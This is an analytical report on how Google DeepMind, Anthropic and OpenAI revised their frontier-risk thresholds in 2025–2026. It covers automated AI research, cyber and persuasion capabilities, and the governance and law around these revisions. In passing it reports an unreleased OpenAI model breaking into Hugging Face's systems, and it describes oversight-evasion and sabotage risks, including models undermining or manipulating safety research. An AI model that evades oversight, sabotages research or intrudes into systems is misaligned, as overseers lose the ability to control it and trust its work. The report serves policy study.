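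Gemini 3 Pro and its predecessor both changed people's minds or behavior more than the flashcards did on most measures. But Gemini 3 Pro did no better than the earlier model, and Google reported that the results were not near the alert threshold.

The study shows that a company can measure a model's influence on people before release, which OpenAI has said it is still working out how to assess. It is less informative about manipulation, since a participant may have changed her mind because the chatbot manipulated her, gave good arguments, or held her attention better than a flashcard would. Signing a petition is also far from severe harm, so Google has to make a large inference from the study to the capability level.

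### Tracked levels and stronger security

Version 3.1 was the only update to Google's framework without a press release, according to frontierrisk in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. Google instead added two short paragraphs to its September 2025 post.

The main addition is the Tracked Capability Level, for abilities that could lead to "significant but not severe harm". There are two so far:

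- **CBRN uplift:** The model helps the same attackers as at the critical level, but the resulting attacks would be less destructive. A model that helps a small group contaminate one building with a toxic chemical might reach this level without coming near the critical one.
- **Stealth and situational awareness:** The model understands its own circumstances and can evade basic oversight well enough that, without further safeguards, Google can't rule out that it would significantly undermine human control.

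When a model reaches a tracked level, Google must assess the risk that remains after safeguards, and an internal body must accept that risk before Google releases the model publicly. When a model reaches a critical level, Google must also write a safety case. Google sets alert thresholds only for the critical levels, and it has not yet added tracked levels for cyberattacks or manipulation.

Google also raised its recommended security for the CBRN, cyber and manipulation levels. Versions 2.0 and 3.0 recommended Security Level 2 on a scale from the research institute RAND. Version 3.1 recommends "Security Level 2+", which adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. Examples include background checks, teams that look for insider threats, and round-the-clock searches for intruders. Anthropic, by contrast, had loosened its security requirements in May 2025, when it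 excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that ASL-3 must stop.

These recommendations have exceptions. In version 2.0, Google DeepMind could use weaker security if a model was no more capable than widely available models that had not demonstrably contributed to severe risks. Since version 3.0, it has been enough that those other models have weaker security. Google DeepMind may also count a release as less risky if a rival's model at the same level is already public with poorer safeguards. Two equally capable models could therefore need different protections, depending on what other companies had already released.

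### Should the earlier alerts be read differently now?

The Deep Think alert and the new CBRN tracked level both lie below the critical level, but the alert was about how soon a model might enable severe harm, while the tracked level is about whether a model already enables lesser harm. Deep Think may well have been above the tracked level, since Google's experts saw substantial uplift in parts of the process. Google made no such finding, because the tracked level did not exist for another eight months.

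The lower tier makes the negative findings less reassuring. Under version 3.0, Google considered a model's severe risks acceptable if the model was below every critical level. Under version 3.1, the model must also be below the tracked levels, or Google must show that safeguards have made the remaining risk acceptable. Google's finding that Deep Think and Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the critical CBRN level did not establish whether either model could help with a smaller attack.

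An earlier finding on misalignment carries over much better. The tracked level for stealth and situational awareness has almost the same wording as the old instrumental reasoning level 1. Gemini 3 Pro solved 3 of 11 challenges on situational awareness and 1 of 4 on stealth, and Google concluded that the model was below level 1. The same results would also put it below the tracked level.

The consequences of reaching that level have changed more than its wording. In version 3.0, Google called the level "illustrative only" and had no rule for deciding whether the risk was acceptable. In version 3.1, Google moved the same ability to a lower tier but committed to periodic risk assessments of any model that has it, including models that only its staff use.

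## What happened to the definitions when harder thresholds were reached in 2026?

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each announced that they had reached a much harder threshold than those reached in 2025. Anthropic rewrote its threshold for automated AI research three times that year, then disclosed in November that it had met the threshold. OpenAI decided in September that its Astra model had reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. OpenAI used a definition from April 2025, although two weeks earlier it had promised to revise the framework containing that definition.

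### From a junior researcher to a doubled pace

Anthropic first set a threshold for AI research in October 2024. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives two reasons for the threshold. AI systems that significantly advance AI development could bring changes faster than the company can evaluate them, and they may be an early sign that AI can automate research in other fields.

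The original threshold covered two very different abilities. One was fully automating the work of an entry-level AI researcher. The other was causing "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling", meaning much faster growth in effective compute. In March 2025, Anthropic split these into separate thresholds to clarify which abilities called for safeguards beyond ASL-3. The lower threshold was AI R&D-4.

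The main danger at the AI R&D-4 threshold was sabotage. A model that does a researcher's job inside an AI company could secretly undermine the company's work, including its safety research. If a model crossed the threshold, Anthropic had to identify the most immediate risks from misaligned goals in the model and explain how it had addressed them.

Anthropic determined on 10 February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, then removed that threshold two weeks later in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The new version has a separate entry for sabotage, and whether a model falls under it depends on how much access AI systems have and whether they could plausibly do lasting damage. A model could meet that description without being able to do everything a junior researcher does, which was the test for AI R&D-4, so the February finding doesn't show whether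 Opus 4.6 would fall under the new entry.

For AI research itself, version 3.0 set a much higher threshold, the ability to "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean either that overall AI capabilities improve twice as fast or that researchers become twice as productive. Anthropic chose the first meaning in April.

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), the company meets the threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. It also meets the threshold if there is a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress, which has three conditions:

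- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at double the rate it would expect without significant help from AI.
- It is plausible that automated research or engineering accounts for much of the doubling, rather than more staff or computing power.
- If the trend continues, progress could speed up even more.

Anthropic wrote on its website that the April changes did not significantly alter the policy's substance. In the changelog, it called them mostly clarifications but acknowledged "some substantive changes" to this threshold. The changelog is more accurate, because Anthropic also changed the baseline. The April wording compares progress with an estimate of how fast it would be today without AI's help, rather than with progress from 2018 to 2024, as the February wording did.

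In July, Anthropic made two of the conditions stricter. The pace must now also be double the fastest Anthropic has seen without significant AI help, measured over at least three generations of models. Further acceleration must be likely, whereas before it only had to be possible.

Anthropic made this change because people had asked whether AI would cross the threshold if it greatly sped up research but overall progress stayed constant or slowed. Anthropic decided that it would not. The threshold is meant to mark the start of "dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems improve their successors faster and faster. Anthropic admitted that this "has proven difficult to operationalize".

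The policy also suggests that it may be sensible to add thresholds that come earlier or are easier to measure, with lighter safeguards. AI R&D-4 was an earlier threshold of this kind until Anthropic abolished it, but the decision on Opus 4.6 showed that it wasn't easy to measure either.

### What a doubled pace means

Doubling the pace takes more than doubling a year's growth, because AI progress multiplies from year to year. In the policy's example, computing power grows threefold in a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, so effective compute grows by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9. At double the pace, two years of this progress happen in one, so effective compute has to grow by a factor of 9 × 9 = 81, not 18.

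Better research may speed up only the algorithmic part of this growth. Suppose AI doubles the pace of algorithmic progress, so that algorithms improve 9-fold (3 × 3) in a year while computing power still grows threefold. Effective compute then grows 27-fold, which is a year and a half of normal progress in one year and falls short of the 81-fold threshold. Reaching 81-fold without faster growth in computing power would require algorithms to improve 27-fold in a year, or three years of normal algorithmic progress.

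Doubling researchers' productivity could achieve even less. If they have twice as many good ideas but must wait as long for computers to test them, algorithms won't improve twice as fast. The policy therefore warns that doubling the inputs to research doesn't necessarily double the rate of progress.

### When AI speeds up research but the pace stays flat

The different wordings lead to different verdicts on the case that prompted the July revision. Suppose effective compute has grown ninefold every year for a long time. This year, chips are scarce and new ideas are harder to find, so effective compute would grow only threefold without AI's help. AI makes up the difference, so growth stays at ninefold.

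Progress is twice as fast as it would be without AI's help, because the same result would then take two years of threefold growth (3 × 3 = 9), but it is no faster than in previous years.

| Version | What the threshold requires | Does the flat case meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Automating entry-level AI research work, or causing a dramatic acceleration in effective scaling | Yes if the AI can do a junior researcher's whole job; otherwise probably not |
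| 2.1, March 2025 | The same two abilities, as separate thresholds | The lower threshold perhaps, the upper one probably not |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one | No if this means overall progress; probably yes if it means researchers' productivity |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Double the pace expected without AI's help, with further acceleration possible | Yes, if progress could then speed up further |
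| 3.4, July 2026 | Double that pace and double the fastest earlier pace, with further acceleration likely | No |

(Under versions 3.1 and 3.4, the case would also meet the threshold if the models could replace Anthropic's entire research staff.)

A practical advantage of the July wording is that Anthropic can at least measure its fastest earlier pace. Under the April wording, the verdict depended heavily on an estimate of how fast progress would have been without AI, which nobody can observe.

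Whether the flat case *should* count depends on how dangerous it is. Anthropic is right that if AI's contribution only offsets a slowdown, the trend may continue. But that balance could be fragile. If chips and ideas became plentiful again while AI still doubled the pace, effective compute would grow 81-fold the next year.

Some of the dangers also don't depend on acceleration. According to the policy, AI systems at this threshold might do much of the research behind the company's risk assessments and might be able to manipulate the evidence. That could happen in the flat case too, since AI would still be doing a large share of the work. The separate entry on sabotage covers part of this problem.

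### The August risk report

Anthropic had to apply the July wording almost immediately, because version 3.4 took effect on 8 July and the company's August Risk Report assessed its models as of 15 July. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the report's public version said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

The private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low. But it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

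METR, which had access to the private version, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking the models had not.

METR calculated from the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a 1.97-fold acceleration. In the policy's example, that would mean roughly 76-fold growth in effective compute instead of 81-fold, a difference that no available method can reliably detect. "Less than two" was true, but METR reasonably thought that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

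The July revision may also have affected the result. Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI caused a speed-up in 2025, but believed its models were "a key factor in the faster trends continuing", as Zinner quotes the report. This resembles the flat case, in which AI maintains a pace that would otherwise fall.

Under the April wording, Anthropic would have had to estimate how far the pace would have fallen without AI. A fall by half could have met the threshold. Under the July wording, it also had to compare the pace with the fastest earlier pace. The 2025 speed-up could have raised that baseline if it lasted long enough and AI had not contributed significantly to it. The published evidence doesn't show whether either change altered the outcome.

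A later evaluator therefore shouldn't treat the models of July 2026 as safely below the threshold. Anthropic had tightened the wording one week before the date its assessment covered, and its own estimate was close to the threshold. These facts don't show that Anthropic revised the threshold to avoid crossing it, and the company gave a coherent reason for the change.

### The November filings

Anthropic reported crossing the threshold in documents for investors. In the United States, a company must file a Form S-1, describing its business and the risks to it, before selling shares to the public. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened.

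A week later, Anthropic went further in its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). According to Zinner, who compared the filings, the company admitted that it had already failed to notice such an acceleration in time and said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

In a second amendment on 10 November, Anthropic said it had determined that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. It also removed a sentence saying it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

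The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, seemed to suggest the opposite. Anthropic wrote that it did not consider this model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain", and that the model did not seem close to being able to replace the company's research staff.

Both statements can be true, because the policy allows Anthropic to meet the threshold by *expecting* a doubled pace. Suppose, using invented figures, that the company measures a pace of 1.7 times the baseline in November and forecasts 2.4 times once its next models are helping with research. It can then say that Mythos 5.2 has not doubled the pace, and that it has met the threshold because it expects a doubling.

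Counting expectations is reasonable because benchmark results arrive well after the research behind a model. A company that waits for the trend to appear in the data may apply safeguards after the acceleration has begun. This was a practical concern because Anthropic had already admitted to missing one acceleration.

But the determination leaves others with little to compare against. Unlike in the 2025 decisions, Anthropic didn't specify which models it meant, nor how much acceleration it expected or when. Even if progress doubles in 2027, outsiders won't know whether it did so for the reasons Anthropic had in mind.

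It is also unclear what the determination requires. Anthropic said it was still "evaluating the implications". Its plans for this threshold include ambitious security research and comprehensive records of its AI development. It has promised to delay development only in certain competitive situations, such as when it has a clear lead in developing a "highly capable" model.

The policy defines a highly capable model as one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the automated-research threshold. A heavily redacted Risk Report that covers such a model must undergo a full outside review. On a literal reading, Anthropic could have met the threshold in November without having any highly capable model, so the review requirement would not yet apply. This may not matter much in practice, because Anthropic's general plans for the threshold also include outside review, and METR had already reviewed the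 relevant part of the August report.

### Had Anthropic already crossed the threshold?

Some critics thought Anthropic had crossed the threshold before the November determination. METR had published a broader assessment five days earlier. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concluded from that assessment that "dramatic acceleration", as the policy defines it, was already under way. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

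She summarized the threshold as requiring a pace twice the fastest earlier one, with AI as a plausible cause. The policy also requires that further acceleration seem likely. Someone who expected the speed-up to level off could therefore accept everything in her summary and still think that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold.

The METR findings also bear on that condition. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR estimated capabilities were improving at roughly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, probably mostly because of AI. METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. Mowshowitz thought a twofold speed-up had "obviously" been happening.

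However, METR's range for the speed-up was about 1.3 to 3 times. In the policy's example, this would correspond to about 17-fold to 729-fold growth in effective compute in a year, which extends from well below the 81-fold threshold to far above it. The critics may well be right that Anthropic crossed the threshold earlier, but the estimate is too uncertain to establish when.

Outsiders can't narrow the range much. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers move faster. The redacted material included forecasts for future models, the kind of evidence Anthropic based its determination on. METR also noted that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have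 settled the matter.

Anthropic's revisions weaken the November determination less than one might expect. The July wording requires a dramatic acceleration to meet every condition of the April wording and some stricter ones. If Anthropic was right that it had met the July version, it would have met the April version too. But a finding that it had not met the July version wouldn't settle whether it had met the April one.

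It is also unlikely that Anthropic tailored the threshold to avoid crossing it, since the company made the threshold stricter in July and still announced in November that it had met it. The determination's main weakness as a reference point is that the evidence for it is unpublished.

It is also specific to Anthropic. A company could double its pace without coming near OpenAI's much higher Critical threshold for AI self-improvement.

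### OpenAI's decision on Astra

On 7 August 2026, almost sixteen months after its definition of Critical in cybersecurity took effect, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, then in development, had reached this level. It had assessed its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High rather than Critical.

Eleven days later, OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would "evolve" its framework to combine its newer safeguards and better reflect the abilities of future models. It gave no date and didn't say it would change the definition of Critical, so the press description of a rewrite is somewhat stronger than OpenAI's wording.

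On that day, OpenAI still said only that Astra "may" meet the threshold. But Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the company had already "determined" that the model presented a Critical risk. Fortune presented a precaution as a finding, as had happened with ChatGPT agent a year earlier.

OpenAI made the actual finding on 1 September. After more tests, the company now believed that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first model to do so (*Path to Astra*, 2026). It released Astra two days later.

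OpenAI's cybersecurity decision was much firmer than those of 2025. The company went from "cannot rule out" to a definite finding in 25 days, whereas in biology it was still treating new models as High as a precaution more than a year after ChatGPT agent.

Much of the difference is probably due to how the tests work. Testers can ask a model to break into real software on an isolated computer and see whether it succeeds, whereas in biology they have to rely on indirect evidence.

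### The definition and the paraphrase

OpenAI printed the exact definition in its September announcement, but opened with a plainer version. The definition concerns "zero-day" exploits, which use flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about. The two versions differ in several ways:

| | OpenAI's written definition | Paraphrase of 1 September |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws | "all severity levels" | Previously unknown flaws, with no mention of severity |
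| Targets | "many hardened real-world critical systems" | "many well-protected systems" |
| Human help | "without human intervention" | "without a person guiding each step" |
| Tools | "tool-augmented" | "with the right tools and access" |
| Another way to qualify | Devising and carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a high-level goal | Not mentioned |

Suppose a model finds moderately serious flaws in many well-protected photo-editing programs, but an engineer has to redirect it twice. This case fits the paraphrase, because nobody guided each step. But it doesn't meet the written definition, because photo editors aren't critical systems, the flaws were all of one severity level, and a person intervened.

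The paraphrase also leaves out the other way a model could meet the definition. For example, a model could be Critical if it could plan and carry out an entirely new kind of attack on a single well-protected power company after being told only to cut off the electricity, even if it couldn't break into many different systems.

OpenAI didn't say explicitly which part of the definition Astra met, but the paraphrase and the evidence both suggest it was the part about zero-day exploits. In expert-led tests, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and made working exploits for them.

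These are strong results, but they don't show how many critical systems OpenAI counts as "many". A browser and an operating system may each run on a huge number of machines, but they are only two products. OpenAI also didn't explain how it had checked for flaws of "all severity levels". It may have had further unpublished evidence.

A plain-language summary is useful, and OpenAI didn't present this one as a new definition, but people could easily come to treat it as one. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model on 3 September, explains the Critical threshold only in the plainer terms. Anyone who later uses those terms to compare a model with Astra would be applying an easier test than the one OpenAI adopted in 2025.

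### What happened to the promised halt?

Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI must halt development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. The framework didn't contain such a standard, so OpenAI still had to write one when it discovered that Astra might be Critical.

OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after a separate security incident, in which one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. It held back its largest planned training run for longer. Smaller-scale training continued under stricter controls. Fortune described the pause as the first time OpenAI had stopped parts of its AI development over safety concerns.

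OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, four days before it announced that Astra was Critical. In that announcement, it also set out what the safeguards for a Critical model must achieve and concluded that Astra's were good enough for release. It therefore never publicly classified Astra as Critical while the model still lacked those safeguards.

This doesn't show that OpenAI broke its framework. OpenAI had not found Astra to be Critical before September, and a company should be free to prepare safeguards before it makes such a finding. But the case provides little evidence about whether OpenAI would completely halt development if it found a model to be Critical before safeguards were ready.

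### Deciding first and revising later

OpenAI apparently still hadn't published a new framework by early December 2026, more than three months after promising one. The April 2025 version therefore remains the one people can check the Astra decision against.

OpenAI hadn't changed its definition since 2025, so it can't have adjusted the wording to fit what it learned about Astra. Anyone who doubts the decision can compare the published results with a definition OpenAI chose long before it had those results. Anthropic's ASL-3 decision lacks this assurance because it came just after the company revised its security rules.

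The order of events at OpenAI complicates later comparisons, however. If the next framework keeps the same definition, a future model that matches Astra on comparable tests should also count as Critical. But if OpenAI returns to its stricter 2023 wording, which covered all software, a future model could match Astra and fall short of Critical without being any less dangerous.

Astra's test results would still be useful after such a change, though some more than others. The model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of developing exploits from known flaws. No later model can beat that score, so the test can't show how much more capable a later model is. OpenAI also worried that Astra might have seen some of ExploitBench's material in training, and built a second test from 20 more recent flaws. That test will go out of date too, as newer models learn about those flaws.

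## Who may revise a framework, and what must they disclose?

OpenAI's chief executive can approve a new version of its Preparedness Framework. Anthropic needs a board vote to revise its framework, and Google doesn't name the people who decide. None of the three needs a regulator's consent to change its definition of a dangerous model.

### Who approves a revision?

OpenAI has separate revision procedures for its Preparedness Framework and its Frontier Governance Framework, the document it wrote in 2026 to meet its legal duties. The table lists each company's written commitments.

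| | Anthropic's policy | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | Google's framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who proposes a change | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Not specified | Any of seven named officers or groups | Not specified |
| Who decides | The board, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Chief executive or a delegate, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | Not named; the legal department runs the process | Not named |
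| How often the company reviews the text | No fixed interval | At least yearly | At least yearly | At least yearly |
| Deadline for publishing a change | The day it takes effect | None | 30 days, for material updates | None |

Anthropic gives the Trust only a consultative role in revisions. The Responsible Scaling Officer has a larger role because the officer approves decisions on models, interprets the policy where it is unclear, and proposes new wording. The officer will know best where the wording fails, but also has to meet the standard it sets.

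At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes and makes a recommendation. The company's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and may decide without the group, so the group can't delay a change. A board committee can review leadership's decision and the board can reverse it, but leadership doesn't need prior approval from either.

Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), only "the appropriate corporate governance bodies", which review the new text, have a role in approving a revision. The framework calls for an early review when there are reasonable grounds to believe that it, or the company's adherence to it, has become materially inadequate.

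OpenAI promised only to "review and potentially update" its framework each year, so it broke no promise by leaving the April 2025 text in place for more than a year. But it also wrote in that text that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached Critical. It then designated Astra as Critical in September 2026 under the same April 2025 version. The expectation was weaker than a commitment, but it had a purpose, because OpenAI had left the safeguards for Critical models to be written later.

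OpenAI has tended to announce revisions in advance. Two months before version 2, OpenAI (2025) said in an update for the Paris AI summit that it was working on a new version with "refinements to our risk thresholds". In August 2026 it told reporters that it was rewriting the framework again. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company presented its new safety measures as part of a broader tightening, not simply a reaction to the breach. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, says the company is working on a framework for documenting the safety of training runs, which may be the promised revision or a separate document.

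Outsiders can learn from such notices that a threshold may change, but not in which direction. None of the three companies promises to publish a draft or invite comments on it.

### What can the public compare?

Anyone who wants to check an old verdict against a new definition needs both texts, and preferably the reason for the change. Google is best at providing the texts, because its current framework links to all three earlier versions. But it provides notes on what changed only for version 3.1, and those notes don't explain why.

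Anthropic does the best job of explaining why it revises its framework. Its change log goes back to 2023 and often discusses a revision at some length, but the entry for version 3.0, the biggest rewrite, is two sentences long and links to a web post. The company promises to keep the current policy on its website but makes no such promise about old versions. It does promise to keep past editions of its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public safety goals.

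OpenAI attached a twelve-item change log to version 2 of its framework and gave reasons for some of the items, but it did not commit to including a change log with future versions.

None of the companies promises a marked-up comparison, which would show every deletion, and the change logs have gaps. In early 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each deleted a threshold for models that help experts develop new biological threats. OpenAI left the deletion out of its log, and Google's notes begin more than a year after its own deletion. A reader could find either change only by comparing the full texts of the old and new versions.

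Anthropic's one rule about the motive for a revision is that it will "strive to avoid" making its Roadmap goals less ambitious simply because it can't achieve them. Critics of its May 2025 security change were asking for something close to this, but the rule covers only the Roadmap, not the policy's thresholds or safeguards. Anthropic also commissions an outside review of its compliance about once a year. The reviewer checks only procedure, so could find that the board had failed to approve a new threshold, but not that the threshold was a bad one.

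### When safeguards depend on rivals

A company can also change what a threshold requires without revising anything, if its framework lets it take competitors into account.

OpenAI added such a clause in April 2025. It applies if another developer creates or releases a model with High or Critical capability and lacks comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" this, it may adjust its own requirements in that risk area, provided that:

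- it judges that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm,
- it publicly acknowledges the adjustment, and
- its safeguards stay more protective than the other developer's, and it shares information to support that claim.

Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. This is accurate but incomplete, because the clause lets OpenAI weaken its safeguards but not remove them entirely.

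Suppose OpenAI normally requires safeguards that withstand skilled attackers for 100 hours, and a rival releases an equally capable model whose safeguards fail after two hours. OpenAI could then accept ten hours if it concluded that the overall risk would hardly rise, but it couldn't accept less than two. If every company had this clause, standards could fall towards those of the least careful company, but not below them.

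If the rival has no safeguards, however, almost any safeguards are more protective, so the judgment about overall risk is the only meaningful constraint. That condition also gets easier to meet as more risky models become available, because each new one adds less risk.

The same document contains a second, less noticeable route. When the Safety Advisory Group decides whether safeguards are sufficient in an ordinary case, it considers four things, including the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning other companies' models that have crossed the thresholds. OpenAI doesn't attach the three conditions to this step, so it could presumably give some weight to a rival's weak safeguards without announcing an adjustment. It isn't clear when a decision stops being an ordinary judgment and falls under the special clause.

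Anthropic's commitments mostly work in the opposite direction, obliging it to do more in certain competitive situations. They cover three cases, two of which concern "highly capable" models, those that cross its threshold for automated AI research:

- **Anthropic is ahead.** It has such a model or will imminently develop one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do so. It must then have a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay development and deployment as needed until it has one or no longer believes it has a significant lead.
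- **Competitors are careful.** It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of this kind. It must then match or exceed their overall efforts to reduce risk, and delay until it can.
- **One competitor has a better safeguard.** If Anthropic could adopt something equally good at similar or lower cost, it must make a significant effort to do so, but needn't delay.

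The first commitment covers a model the company "will imminently develop", so it could apply to Anthropic's November 2026 determination, which rested on expectations about future models. But the commitment also requires clear evidence that rivals are well behind, and Anthropic admits it will often lack the information to tell which case it is in.

None of the commitments requires a delay when a careless rival is close behind, which is the situation Anthropic had in mind when it gave up its unconditional promises. In that situation, Anthropic may argue from marginal risk, meaning that its own models add relatively little to the danger other companies' models already pose. If it makes this argument while it considers the industry-wide risk high, its Risk Report must discuss its competitors' capabilities and safeguards, the benefits of going ahead, and what it has done to alert the public and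 governments.

If the argument that rivals are just as dangerous plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, both the board and the Trust must approve the report. Oddly, the Trust can block such a decision but not a change of wording that would put the same model below the threshold.

Google has the loosest arrangement because it can count a rival's weaker safeguards in its own favor without rigorously confirming the facts or announcing that it has done so. For deployment safeguards, however, Google lists other companies' models as a consideration only for misuse, not at its AI research levels. For security against theft, it may consider its competitors in both areas.

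### What does the law add?

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large AI developers to review their frameworks at least once a year. A developer that makes a "material modification" must publish the modified framework and a justification within 30 days.

The law doesn't define "material". Correcting a typo surely isn't material, and a change that could reverse a verdict on a real model surely ought to be. For changes in between, the company makes the first judgment about whether its own revision is material. Anthropic described its April 2026 changes as mostly clarifications, with some substantive changes to one threshold, which suggests how hard that judgment can be.

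The 30 days also run from the change, so a company can act on a revision before explaining it. Suppose a company raises a threshold on 1 June and releases a model the next day that would have crossed the old one. It could wait until 1 July to publish the new wording and its reasons. Anthropic's own rule is stricter because it requires the company to publish a revision by the day the revision takes effect. Neither rule would have prevented Anthropic from changing its security standard eight days before it activated ASL-3.

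The law may not require a company to justify revisions to the document that contains its best-known thresholds. OpenAI has named the Frontier Governance Framework, not the Preparedness Framework, as its framework under SB 53. Anthropic likewise says it will use separate documents to address legal requirements that differ from its policy or go beyond it.

For some changes this makes little difference. OpenAI's legal document, which SB 53 covers, repeats the Critical definition for cybersecurity almost word for word, and the company has promised to keep the document up to date with its policies. If OpenAI rewrote that definition, it would presumably have to change both texts and justify the change to the legal document. But the legal document doesn't contain the Critical test for AI self-improvement that requires a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. OpenAI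 could apparently change the fifth to a tenth in the Preparedness Framework, making the test harder to meet, without modifying the legal document.

The European Union's Code of Practice is broader in one respect, because it covers any update to a framework. Its signatories, who include all three companies, must record how and why they changed the framework, along with a version number and date, and give the EU's AI Office the new text within five business days. The Code is voluntary, but signatories can use it to show that they comply with duties under the EU's AI Act that have applied since August 2025. The Act set August 2026 as the date from which the European Commission could impose fines for breaches.

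The public may see less of a framework than the regulator does, because the Code requires at most that developers publish a summary. OpenAI describes its Frontier Governance Framework as a public summary of a fuller document.

New York's RAISE Act was due to take effect on 1 January 2027, so it did not apply to any of the revisions made in 2025 and 2026. As amended, it closely follows California's approach to publishing and updating frameworks.

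### Does a revision reopen old decisions?

No company rule expressly requires a developer that changes a definition to restate or retest an earlier determination, and neither does the California law or the EU Code. The duty to reassess nearly always depends on a change in the model or its use.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework applies to any "new or updated deployment" that might plausibly reach a threshold that existing safeguards don't address. Examples include a new frontier model, a significant new feature, and the release of a model's weights. An unchanged model already on the market wouldn't be covered just because OpenAI lowered a threshold.

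An old negative finding can also apply to new models. OpenAI explains in a footnote that if it decides a model is below High, versions it fine-tunes, distills (trains a smaller model on the larger one's outputs) or compresses from that model ordinarily need no extra safety measures, unless there is reason to believe they are significantly more capable. OpenAI doesn't say what happens if it has since redefined High. Read literally, the footnote could let a finding under the old definition keep exempting new models under the new one.

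Google assesses a model before its first external release, and assesses later versions if they are capable enough to undermine the case that the risk is acceptable. It may do more, but when it introduced its lower CBRN level in April 2026, it did not promise to reassess existing models.

Anthropic comes closest to having a duty to restate earlier determinations. Each Risk Report must cover all publicly available models, so Anthropic must reassess any model that stays on the market every three to six months, under the latest wording. But it doesn't have to say whether the determination would have been different under the previous wording. Once Anthropic withdraws a model, the duty ends, and the last determination stands under the definition that applied when it was made.

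The legal rules also tie new reports to changes in a model or in the evidence about its risks. SB 53 requires a company to publish a report when it releases a new or substantially modified model. The EU Code requires companies to update a model's report if they have reasonable grounds to think that their case for accepting its risks no longer holds. OpenAI's examples of such grounds are an increase in the model's capabilities, a riskier use and a serious incident. Every six months, OpenAI also considers whether to update the reports on its most capable models, but it won't deem an update necessary if a model's capabilities haven't materially changed. Changing a definition wouldn't by itself require an updated report, though new evidence of danger that led to the change probably would.

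There is a reasonable case for these limits. Retesting every old model after every edit would take staff away from newer and usually more dangerous ones. If the latest model is below a revised threshold, weaker predecessors probably are too. But if the latest model is above the threshold, its predecessors could be on either side. A company could then compare the old test results with the new wording, which would take far less work than repeating the tests.

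Google revisited its decision on Gemini 2.5 Deep Think after revising its framework, but nothing required it to disclose which version of the CBRN level it had used.

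## Would the 2025 determinations come out the same under today's definitions?

OpenAI's decision on ChatGPT agent would come out the same today, because OpenAI still uses the definition it applied in July 2025. For Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and OpenAI's old persuasion ratings, the current definitions and published evidence aren't enough to tell whether the outcome would change. These conclusions are this report's own analysis, because the companies haven't published reassessments under the current definitions.

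### The four parts of a determination

A company reaches its verdict on a model by applying a definition and a standard of proof to the evidence. A full determination also includes the safeguards the company must then apply. A revision can change any one of these parts without changing the others.

Suppose a company's threshold is an uplift of 25 percentage points in the share of biology graduates who complete a harmless practice version of some laboratory work. It tests two groups of 100 graduates, and 50 succeed with the model while 20 succeed without it. The measured uplift is 30 points, but with groups this small the true figure could be anywhere from about 17 to 43. The company's policy requires safeguards unless it can show that the model is below the threshold, and it can't show that, so it applies them.

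Here is what happens if one part changes at a time:

- **Definition.** The company raises the threshold to 50 points. Even the top of the range is now too low, so the model is below the threshold.
- **Evidence.** The company repeats the trial with 1,000 graduates in each group and gets the same percentages. The range shrinks to about 26 to 34 points, and the precaution becomes a finding that the model has crossed the threshold.
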